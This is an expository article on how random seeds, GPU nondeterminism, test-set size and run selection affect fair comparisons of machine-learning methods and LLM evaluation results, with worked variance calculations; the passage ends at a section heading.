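# Random seeds, restarts and validation-based selection in fair comparisons of machine-learning methods

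## What a random seed controls and what a comparison asks

In machine learning, a program uses examples instead of hand-written rules to build a model that makes predictions. The procedure for building the model is called the method, and much of the field's research consists of comparing methods. A researcher trains one model with a new method and another with an older one, scores both on the same examples and reports which did better. Most methods involve random choices during training, so two runs of one method on the same data can produce models with different scores. A gap between two methods' scores may therefore come from the methods or from luck.

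A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, an opinion piece about language-processing research, describes five uses of seeds. Researchers train from several seeds to pick the best model, to combine several models into one predictor, or to see how sensitive a method is to chance. They also fix a single seed so that others can repeat the work, and they vary only the seed to compare two methods' spreads of scores. Bethard calls the last two uses risky, although the last has well-known advocates.

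### Where the random numbers come from

Computers mostly get random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by its starting point. A toy generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it always gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10. Starting from 2, it gives 13, 4, 7, 6, 1. Dividing these numbers by 16 gives fractions between 0 and 1, which a program can turn into coin flips or shuffles. Because the toy generator has only 16 possible states, the sequence from 2 soon reaches 7 and then repeats the first sequence. Generators used in practice have cycles so long that this hardly matters.

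They also have much larger internal states. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, keeps 624 integers and a position marker. A seed such as 42 is too small to fill that state, so a seeding routine expands it. Libraries differ in how they do this and in how they turn the generator's output into fractions. After seeding with 42, the first fraction is 0.639 from Python's own module, 0.375 from the older interface of the numerical library NumPy, and 0.882 from the deep-learning library PyTorch. A seed therefore determines the random numbers only in combination with the software that uses it. Nobody has a reason in advance to expect a better model from 42 than from 43.

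### One classifier, from raw data to score

Suppose we train a small neural network to tell gamma radiation from background noise. The data are 19,020 simulated particle showers in a telescope, each with ten measurements and a correct label. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (Raste, Singh and colleagues, 2022) used this dataset among others. Randomness enters before training starts, because we first divide the showers at random. A typical split of 60, 20 and 20 percent gives 11,412 for training, 3,804 for validation and 3,804 for testing.

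Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce its errors on the training set. The validation set is used to make design decisions, including the choice of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that must be chosen before training. The test set is used only to score the result of those decisions. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, treat this separation as the golden rule of data splitting, because a score on data used to make a choice comes out too high. Their list of common violations includes choosing the random seed on the same data used to compute the reported result.

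Training starts from random weights because, if every weight began at the same value, the units in a layer would all receive the same corrections and stay identical. The algorithm then improves the weights step by step, and the final weights depend on the starting ones. Each step uses a small batch of the 11,412 showers, and the algorithm reshuffles the whole set before every full pass, so chance also decides which showers share a batch and in what order the batches are used. Many networks also use dropout, which sets a random selection of the units' outputs to zero at each step so that the network does not fit the training examples too closely. A network for photographs would usually add data augmentation, which randomly alters each training image, for example by cropping or mirroring it, to get more variety from a limited dataset.

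Raste and colleagues searched for hyperparameters by drawing 500 random combinations of settings for each method and keeping the best. They judged each combination by five-fold cross-validation, in which five parts of the data take turns as the validation set. Another 500 draws might have led to different settings.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, write the whole pipeline as one expression:

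h = Opt(S, HOpt(S))

Here S is the training and validation data together. HOpt searches for hyperparameters, Opt trains a model with the ones HOpt finds, and h is the trained model. Opt has its own random inputs (initial weights, order of the training data, dropout, augmentation), and HOpt has others (the data splits it uses, the hyperparameter combinations it tries). Fixing the seed of Opt does not fix the random choices in HOpt. Tuning once and then training from five seeds captures only part of the random variation in the result.

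Programs often use more than one seed for these jobs. Raste and colleagues used a "data seed" for the split and a separate "model seed" for training. With both fixed, they trained and scored 50 times on housing-price data and got the same result every time, so the two seeds accounted for all the variation in that setup. They trained on CPUs, but on GPUs some fast low-level operations vary between runs and aren't controlled by a seed, according to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021).

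### Five scores and three summaries

One pass through the pipeline yields one number, and Bouthillier and colleagues treat that number as a single draw from a distribution of possible scores. Several draws say more. Suppose that five runs of method A, on one fixed split with five model seeds, classify these percentages of the test showers correctly: 85.1, 86.4, 84.7, 86.0 and 85.3. (The figures are invented.)

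The mean of the five scores is 427.5 / 5 = 85.5. The standard deviation measures how far single runs tend to lie from the mean. The deviations are −0.4, 0.9, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, and their squares add up to 1.90. Dividing by four gives 0.475, and the square root of that is 0.69. The divisor is one less than the number of runs because the mean came from the same five scores, which makes the deviations slightly too small. The standard error measures how uncertain the mean is. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which is 0.69 / √5 = 0.31.

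People often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, and researchers do not always state which one they report after the ± sign. More runs give a better estimate of the standard deviation but do not push it towards zero, because results still vary from run to run. The standard error does shrink with more runs, but halving it takes four times as many.

Neither figure includes the error from testing on a limited sample. A model that would be right on 85.5% of all possible showers will not score exactly 85.5% on 3,804 of them. If its errors are independent, this test-sampling noise has a standard deviation of √(0.855 × 0.145 / 3,804), or 0.57 percentage points, nearly as large as the spread between seeds in the example. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula closely fitted the variation they saw on resampled data in three classification tasks. More seeds cannot remove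 this error, because every run uses the same test showers.

Now add a method B, also invented, with a wider spread.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.1 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| B | 83.0 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 86.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 1.88 | 0.84 |

Which is better? It depends on what the person asking will do with the answer.

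### Which trained model is better?

A buyer of a finished model cares only about that model. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of a company that builds an instrument for classifying blood cells. The company trains a classifier and sells it inside the instrument. Nobody will retrain it, so the results other seeds would have given don't matter to the buyer. A buyer choosing between the two models from run 1 should take A's, and one choosing between the two from run 2 should take B's. The only uncertainty about which model is better comes from test-sampling noise, and a large enough test set can reduce that noise enough for a confident answer.

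A significant difference between two trained models is not enough to show that one method is better than the other. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, demonstrated this by comparing a method with itself. For each of seven language tasks, they trained the same network 100,000 times from different seeds, split the models at random into two equal groups, and ran a standard significance test on pairs with one model from each group. With a threshold of 5%, a sound comparison of methods should give a significant difference in about 5% of pairs, but theirs gave one in 11% to 34%, depending on the task. The test itself was valid, because it concerns two particular models, and those often did differ. The mistake is to infer from such a difference that one method is better, since both models in each pair came from the same method.

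### Which method gives the better typical run?

Dietterich's other case is an email program that learns to filter junk by periodically retraining on the messages each user flags. The vendor ships a method, and thousands of users each get their own run of it, good or bad. The vendor therefore cares about the mean. A's mean is higher, 85.5 to 85.0, but the standard errors are too large to conclude from five runs that A is better.

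Reimers and Gurevych distinguish the mean from a second reasonable meaning of "typical", which is that a method is more likely to win when each trains once. In the table, A's run beats B's in 15 of the 25 possible pairings, and the two meanings agree. They can disagree when distributions are skewed, because a method that usually wins narrowly but sometimes fails badly can have the lower mean.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, formally distinguish a trained model from the method that produced it. They write the model as f = A(D; ξ), where A is the method, D the training data and ξ the random seed. The model's risk is its expected loss on a new example, with f held fixed. The method's risk is the average of the model's risk over fresh draws of both D and ξ. Held-out data suffice to evaluate one model, but Luo and Barber prove that no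 test that only runs the method and looks at the output can give much information about the method's risk, unless the available data are many times larger than the training set in question.

Running five seeds on one split therefore shows only how a typical run performs when trained on that training set. This is still useful if the claim is limited to that training set. Ferrer and colleagues recommend reporting how much a method gained when trained on a specific, published list of examples, rather than claiming that it gains that much in general.

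Bethard goes further, arguing that a family of models includes every hyperparameter setting, so runs that differ only in their seed are a small and biased sample of it. His objection holds for an architecture that every user will retune, where the comparison has to vary the tuning as well as the seed. But if the method is a recipe that users will follow with its settings unchanged, varying the seed alone samples exactly the results they will get.

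### Which gives the better result when n runs compete and one survives?

Some models, such as the machine translation systems that Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) mention in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, take a team months to prepare and then stay in service for years. Such a team can train n models and keep the one with the best validation score, so the average run matters little to it. Suppose run 2 in the table has the best validation score for both methods. B then wins, 87.2 to 86.4, although its mean is lower. B's wide spread is a problem for the email vendor, but it helps a team that can discard bad runs.

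The question can't be answered without stating n, the number of runs, because the expected best of fifty runs is higher than the expected best of five. Bajgar and colleagues complain that papers reporting a "best single model" often omit this number. When training takes too many resources to repeat, or must be done separately for each customer, they recommend reporting the mean or median instead.

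### Fair, and reproducible in two senses

A comparison is fair when it addresses the same question for both methods and uses the same data, the same rule for selecting runs, the same number of runs and the same search budget for each. The methods need not share a seed, because two networks with different numbers of weights use up the random sequence differently, and a seed that gives one a lucky start may not help the other. Ferrer and colleagues warn that sharing a seed does not rule out chance as the explanation for a difference. Sharing a test set also has limits. Bouthillier and colleagues accept the reason for it, that methods should be compared on the same basis, but point out that the proper basis is the population from which the examples came.

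"Reproducible" has several competing definitions. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as getting them from new data. For seeds, the distinction that matters is between repeating a computation to the last digit and reaching the same conclusion with fresh randomness. The second is a weaker test than replication as the report defines it, because the data stay the same.

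Exact repetition helps researchers diagnose failed runs. Bertrand and colleagues imagine a researcher whose runs mostly score between 91% and 94%, except for one at 74%. To find out whether the shuffle, the initial weights or the dropout caused the failure, the researcher must be able to reproduce it. But exact repetition does not make a result correct, because code with an undetected error gives the same wrong answer when it is run again.

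Fixing the seed also does not make a conclusion general. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, ranked eight network architectures by test accuracy, then retrained them all from new seeds and ranked them again. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the order changed greatly from one trial to the next. Anyone who reran the code with the same seed would have reproduced the same ranking, but most of these rankings would have changed under another seed. On CIFAR100, a harder set of photographs, the order changed much less. A single run on either dataset would not have shown how much the ranking depended on the seed.

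## Fixing the seed: what it makes repeatable and what it does not

Researchers often pick one seed and train every method in a comparison from it. The argument for doing so has three steps.

1. With the seed fixed, anyone who trains the method again gets the same model and the same score.
2. If all methods use the same seed, they all get the same random choices, so none is luckier than the others.
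3. Any difference that remains between their scores must come from the methods themselves.

Much of the attraction is the price, since each method needs only one run. (Bethard objects on a separate ground, that a fixed seed leaves untuned something researchers could tune.)

### Why the same seed can give a different model

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change their total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 4 again changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order can still matter. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in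 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the program produces 102 different totals, all close to zero.

Neural networks usually train on GPUs, processors that do thousands of calculations at once. Fixing the seed does not always make this training repeatable. To add up a long list, a GPU splits it among threads and then combines their subtotals. In one fast method, the atomic add, each thread adds its subtotal to the total as soon as it finishes. The order in which threads finish can vary from run to run, and no seed controls it. Adding the subtotals in a different order can slightly change the rounding error and therefore the weights, and every later training step builds on those weights.

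*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes two more causes. Software often prepares training data in several parallel processes, which can finish out of order even when the seed has fixed the shuffle. Libraries also time several algorithms for the same operation at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which may differ from run to run.

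To measure the effect, they trained six image classifiers 16 times each without fixing the seeds, then 16 times each with all seeds fixed. Fixing the seeds gave every run of a network the same initial weights, data order, dropout and augmentation. They repeated this with 11 combinations of software versions, always on one machine. The table gives the widest spread of test accuracy they found for each network, in percentage points.

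| Network | Dataset | Best minus worst, seeds free | Standard deviation | Best minus worst, seeds fixed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | MNIST | 10.8 | 2.6 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | MNIST | 10.6 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| LeNet5 | MNIST | 90.4 | 38.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| ResNet38 | CIFAR10 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR10 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR100 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

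Fixing the seeds helped the small digit classifiers a lot. Four of the 16 LeNet5 runs with free seeds ended below 20% accuracy, but none of the runs with fixed seeds did. For the three larger networks, the spread was about as wide with fixed seeds as with free ones. WRN-28-10 scored from 77.3% to 80.2% in 16 identically seeded runs, and its accuracy on the test set's 21 pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. These are the extremes of many experiments, and the test set had only 2,500 images, so the 2.9-point difference in overall accuracy is about 70 images.

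Such a spread can reverse a comparison. Over 16 identically seeded runs of each network, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%, but the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run scored 91.4%. A researcher who trained each network once, from the same fixed seed, could have reported ResNet38 as a full point better. Of 901 researchers and practitioners surveyed by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% were unaware or unsure that identically seeded runs can differ.

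To make a run repeatable, the program has to seed every random generator it uses (Pham and colleagues set four seeds, for Python, its hash function, NumPy and TensorFlow), load data in a single process, and use only operations that add numbers in a fixed order. Running everything on one CPU thread would also work, but many models would then take months or years to train.

### Language models at temperature 0

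A trained model's output can vary too. A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every candidate token a probability, and the program normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature 0, the program always takes the likeliest token. It draws no random numbers, so the seed has no effect, and the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

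Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The usual explanation for why results vary even with a fixed seed is that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes them and disagrees. Training often needs atomic adds, which sum numbers in whatever order the threads finish, but producing text with a finished model normally does not. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results. The batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together, does vary.

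Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a sum of four numbers. If one request is alone in the batch, the GPU splits its sum between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, there is enough work to give each processor whole sums, so it computes a + b + c + d from left to right. Rounding can make the two totals differ, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the standard operations with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence for its explanation.

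A rounding error can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model's two most likely next words were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. With the same prompt in a different set-up, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. After one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the answers become increasingly different.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for a model that reasons at length before answering, tested on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. In BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. In the 32-bit format FP32, which keeps about seven digits, the standard deviation was zero.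 The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

Changing the hardware often changes the output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of GPU using BF16. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the generated text differed between at least two of the GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems. Even on a single GPU, outputs differed in up to 25% of comparisons between runs with different seeds, because the batches were made up differently. One model's standard prompt also includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts, and the resulting differences looked like a hardware effect.

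*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that the number format also matters. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that agents' scores on long tasks also vary at temperature 0.

### What repeatability costs

Software that always adds numbers in the same order cannot always use the fastest method. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds in deterministic mode, which one improvement reduced to 42. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's improved version.

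Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Zhao and colleagues found that operations made independent of batch size reduced a server's output by up to 74%. Their alternative, which keeps most of the fast operations and pads every batch to the same size while the model writes its answer, raised output by 15% to 324% over the slower approach. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower operations, and output fell by 56%. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead for the deterministic software that the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote for its own models. Users can now turn on batch-independent operations in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, though vLLM's *batch invariance* page says they may slow the program down.

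Most of these systems guarantee the same answer only on the same type of hardware. Cooper and colleagues go further by fixing the order of additions in the layers that do most of the computation. Those layers then gave identical results on all three types of GPU. Their system also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the earlier remedy from Yuan and colleagues, which does the arithmetic in FP32. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, one problem still gave a different result, because of an operation they had not fixed.

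Deterministic training can also be slower. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, studied attention, the operation that relates each token in a text to the others. Making its training step deterministic slowed that step by up to 37.9%, and better scheduling then made the deterministic step up to 1.28 times as fast as before. Making the other operations deterministic adds little overhead, and Qiang and colleagues describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition of large models "a tractable engineering problem", and these results support that view. A team that controls its hardware and software can make its runs repeatable if it accepts the overhead, but setting a seed is only part of what this requires.

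### A seed that never reached the shuffler

A program can also fail to pass its seed to every random number generator it uses. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (Liu and Wu, 2026) modifies a model that answers questions about images, letting image information skip most of the later layers. Liu and Wu trained the model with seeds 1, 2 and 3 and reported the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Their code passed the seed to the generator that controls initial weights and dropout, but not to the one that shuffles the training data, so all three runs went through the 665,000 examples in the same order.

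The mistake was easy to miss because nothing crashed and the three seeds gave different scores. On one set of science questions, the scores were 64.65%, 64.80% and 64.65%, which Liu and Wu report as 64.7 ± 0.1. A variant of their method scored 63.5 ± 0.2. The gap between the two methods is much larger than either spread, but the spreads leave out any variation from data order, and the gap might be larger or smaller with another order.

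Liu and Wu disclose the problem in an appendix, with the score of every run. They argue that the reported spread is still a lower bound, because reshuffling would, if anything, add variation. That is correct on average over all possible data orders, but it may not hold for the one order they used, since the initial weights may matter more under some orders than under others. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of any spread. One line of code that seeds all the generators just before training would fix the problem. Printing the first few training examples under each seed would have revealed it.

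### Does a shared seed share the luck?

Even when every generator is seeded and the software is fully deterministic, two different networks given the same seed do not start on equal terms. The toy generator described earlier gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 from seed 7. Suppose network A has two weights in its first layer and three in its second, while network B has three in each. A's first layer gets 6 and 1, and its second gets 8, 11 and 10. B's first layer gets 6, 1 and 8, and its second gets 11, 10 and 5. The second layers have the same shape but unrelated starting weights. If the program then shuffles the data with the same generator, A's shuffle begins from 5 and B's from 12, so the data order also differs. Even the starting weights that match do not make the comparison equal, because the effect of each weight depends on all the others.

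If separate random generators control the data split, the data order and the starting weights, two networks of different sizes can train on the same examples in the same order. Methods that use the same network and differ only in a setting such as the learning rate can also share their starting weights.

### What sharing does to the difference

Let A and B now stand for the scores of two methods in a pair of runs that share some random choices. Their means are μA and μB and their standard deviations σA and σB. The difference A − B departs from its own mean by (A − μA) − (B − μB). Squaring this and taking the average, written E, gives

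Var(A − B) = E[(A − μA)²] + E[(B − μB)²] − 2E[(A − μA)(B − μB)]

The two squared terms are the variances of A and B. The product term is their covariance, which equals ρσAσB, where ρ is the correlation between the scores. So

Var(A − B) = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

If the scores are unrelated, ρ is zero and the variances add. If the shared choices help or hurt both methods together, ρ is positive and the difference varies less. If they help one and hurt the other, ρ is negative and the difference varies more. The mean of A − B is μA − μB whatever the value of ρ, so sharing random choices can make a comparison more precise but does not make it fairer on average.

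If runs with the same number in the previous section's table of invented scores shared a data order, A's lead over B in the five pairs is 2.1, −0.8, 0.6, −0.8 and 1.4 points, with a mean of 0.5. The two methods' scores have variances of 0.475 and 3.525 and a correlation ρ of 0.89. The variance of the difference is therefore 1.69, compared with 4.00 for unrelated runs, so pairing reduces the standard error of the mean lead from 0.89 to 0.58. Unpaired runs would need about 12 per method, instead of five, to be as precise. Paired tests don't require an estimate of ρ, because they use the five differences, whose standard deviation already reflects it. An estimate of ρ from five pairs would be nearly useless anyway, since its 95% confidence interval here runs from about 0.05 to 0.99.

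Real comparisons may gain much less. A shared split is the most dependable source of correlation between two methods' scores, because a random split that puts unusually hard examples in the test set lowers both. This matters when the comparison uses several splits, since a single fixed split affects all runs of a method alike and doesn't add to the spread of their scores.

A shared data order could also help, for instance if a batch of mislabeled examples near the end of training damages both models. Results from Pham and colleagues cast doubt on whether it helps much with larger networks. In their three larger networks, runs of the same method with the same starting weights and data order varied about as much as runs that shared nothing, so sharing the seed produced little correlation even between two runs of one method. Two different methods diverge from the first step by far more than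 a rounding error, so deterministic software would probably not make their results correlate, and unrelated starting weights add no correlation.

A pair of runs from a single seed can show which method is better on average only if Var(A − B) is small compared with the square of the gap between the means. Even with a correlation of 1, the formula gives a variance of (σA − σB)², which is zero only if both methods have the same spread. In the invented example, swapping the methods causes A's lead in run 1 and B's lead in run 2, but neither lead establishes which method is better on average.

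### Uses of a fixed seed

One seed is enough for debugging a failed run, because only that run has to be repeated. Qiang and colleagues give diagnosing unstable training as a main reason to make training deterministic. Exact repetition also helps with routine software tests. If an update should not change the model's output but does, the update contains an error. Without exact repetition, an engineer would have to decide whether the change was only numerical noise.

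Fixed seeds are also useful for auditing. Cooper and colleagues mention finance, healthcare and law, where a company may have to reproduce a model's exact response. In research, an auditor who reruns published code with the published seed and gets the same digits has confirmed that this code produced the reported score. The auditor cannot tell from the match how many other seeds the researchers tried first. To make such a check possible, researchers also need to record details such as the type of GPU, the library versions, the number format, the batch size and the complete prompt.

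A paired comparison needs several fixed seeds. Each source of randomness gets its own generator, and both methods in a pair use the same split and data order, which change from one pair to the next. If the researchers publish the seeds along with the scores, a reader can rerun any pair and see how much the difference between the methods' scores varies across pairs.

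## How much scores differ between seeds

Papers often report a score such as 76.2 ± 1.3 without stating which of three possible sources of variation the 1.3 refers to.

- Someone could train the method again from another seed. The spread of the scores comes from seed variance.
- Someone could test the same model on different examples of the same kind. The resulting spread is test-sampling noise.
- Someone could put the same questions to the same finished language model again. Because the program usually draws each token at random, some of the answers will change.

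Asking one model the same questions a hundred times shows nothing about what another training run would have produced.

### The size of test-sampling noise

The formula that gave the test-sampling noise in the gamma-ray example works for any score that is a share of questions answered correctly. Each question adds 1 or 0 to the total, and if the model is right with probability p, that number has a variance of p(1−p). The variances of N independent questions add up to Np(1−p). Dividing the total by N to get a share divides the variance by N², so the standard deviation is

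√(p(1−p)/N)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies this formula to HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 4 percentage points. On a competition with 30 problems, it would be 9 points. The standard deviation is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% or 100%, so for a model that solves 95% of HumanEval it is 1.7 points.

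If a model's answers vary, the formula covers that variation too. Wang separates the two parts with the law of total variance:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance of the answers to one question

Suppose two models each average 50% on a test of 100 questions. The first always gets the same 50 right, while the second has a 50% chance of getting each question right. The binomial formula gives both a standard deviation of 5 points. The first model scores exactly 50% on every rerun, so all of its uncertainty comes from which questions happened to be on the test. The second model's scores vary by about 5 points between reruns, and averaging many reruns would remove that error.

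A small spread between reruns can be misleading. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, reports three runs of one model at temperature 0 with different seeds. The standard deviation was below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. The paper warns against using this figure to judge whether two models differ, because every run used the same questions.

### Which random choices matter most

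Bouthillier and colleagues measured the sources of variation in training on five tasks: classifying photographs, labeling the pixels in photographs, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained with 200 different seeds and held the other sources fixed. To vary the data, they used bootstrapping, which draws training examples at random with replacement. The examples never drawn serve as test data.

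Resampling the data caused the most variation. The variance from initial weights was generally less than half as large, and about the same as the variance from data order. These variances do not add up to the total variance because the sources interact.

They also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three search algorithms, allowing 200 trials per search. On average, the searches caused as much variance as the initial weights did.

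Bootstrapping changes both the training examples and the test examples, so either could explain the large effect of data. The binomial formula fits closely even though it ignores the training set, which suggests that the effect comes from the limited size of the test set. One of the language tasks had only 277 test examples, and at 66% accuracy the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.8 points. For the photograph task, with 10,000 test examples and 91% accuracy, it gives 0.3 points. Data resampling would probably matter less in a benchmark with a very large test set.

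Raste and colleagues also found that the choice of split affected scores more than the model seed did in tabular data. They retrained each method 50 times with new model seeds on one split, and 50 times on new splits with one model seed. On the gamma-ray data, they scored models by the probability that a random gamma shower gets a higher rating than a random noise shower. The neural network's best and worst scores differed by 0.006 across model seeds and by 0.015 across splits. For a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, the differences were 0.002 and 0.014.

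In a grid of ten splits and ten model seeds on the bike-rental data, the same three splits gave the lowest errors for all four methods, and one split gave the highest errors for all of them. Methods that use the same split therefore share much of their luck. More surprisingly, the error of a network without dropout or shuffling varied over a range two and a half times as wide as the standard network's on this dataset, even though it had fewer sources of randomness.

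### Searching 10,000 seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained the same small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with each of the first 10,000 seeds. Each run took 30 seconds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. It ranged from 89.01% for the worst seed to 90.83% for the best, a gap of 1.82 points, which Picard says the field would treat as significant.

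He also trained networks with 500 seeds for longer. The average rose to 90.70%, but the standard deviation was still 0.20 points. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, he took three networks that others had already trained and continued training each with 50 seeds. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by 0.37 to 0.46 points.

The 1.82-point gap between the best and worst seeds is about what ordinary variation produces over 10,000 runs. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.23, the best and worst of 10,000 draws will be about 1.8 points apart on average, while the best and worst of five will be only about 0.5 points apart. A gap between best and worst is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs, and the standard deviation is better for comparing experiments of different sizes.

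Picard worries more that the field searches over seeds without meaning to. Researchers submit more than 10,000 papers a year to the major computer vision conferences, and for each one they try and drop many small changes. Even a change that makes a method no better or worse can change its score by chance, as a new seed would. If researchers keep the best result and reviewers favor high scores, published results will tend to be lucky.

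He acknowledges that his CIFAR-10 accuracy only roughly matched that of the best systems of 2016, and that better training might reduce the spread between seeds. He also notes that the ImageNet runs may understate the spread, because they shared all their starting weights except those in the last layer.

### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2024) asked whether a high-scoring seed gives a better model or just a better score on one set of test images. He trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. With the longest training, 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

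He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some runs really were better, those that did well on one half should also do well on the other. But the quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the single best run was no better than average on the second half.

Equally good models can get different scores because each makes its own mistakes on the hard images. Suppose 900 of the 10,000 images are so ambiguous that each run has a 50% chance of getting each one right, and every run gives the same answers on the rest. The number of correct answers then has a variance of 900 × 0.25 = 225 and a standard deviation of 15 images, or 0.15 percentage points. This matches the spread Jordan observed, even though no run in this example is better than another on new images.

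The example assumes that mistakes on different images are independent, and Jordan checked this. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of networks would have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did.

In general, let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i, and n the number of images. If the mistakes are independent, the variance of the test score between runs is

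(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Any variance beyond this means that mistakes on different images are correlated, so some runs do better on many images at once. Jordan proves that the excess, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance between runs on an unlimited supply of test images. For the longest training, the standard deviation was 0.149 points on the test set and an estimated 0.033 points on unlimited images.

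For tasks with two classes, a single run is enough to estimate how much test scores vary between seeds. Jordan relies on an earlier finding that the votes of repeatedly trained networks are well calibrated, meaning that if a share q of runs label a picture "cat", about a share q of such pictures are cats. A randomly chosen run is wrong on such a picture if it votes "cat" and the picture is something else, or the reverse. Each case has probability q(1 − q), so the error rate is 2q(1 − q). The variance of the vote between runs is q(1 − q), half the error rate. If runs hardly differ in true quality, the variance of the test score is therefore about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. With 10% errors on 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.71 percentage points. The formula fitted 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

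The binomial formula would give 0.95 points in that example, which is larger than the spread between seeds on a fixed test set because it also includes the variation from drawing new test examples. For Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, the binomial figure is 0.23 points, which includes the spread of 0.15 points between seeds. Averaging over infinitely many seeds would still leave an error of about 0.17 points from the choice of test images.

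Fully trained classifiers like Jordan's hardly differ in intrinsic quality from seed to seed, contrary to Picard's conclusion that some seeds are better than others. Picard's warning about published scores still holds, because a researcher can raise a benchmark score by reporting a lucky run, even though almost none of the gain will carry over to new images. Anyone comparing two methods by one run each also has to allow for the full spread of 0.15 points per method, because benchmark scores include that spread whatever causes it.

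### When runs really do differ

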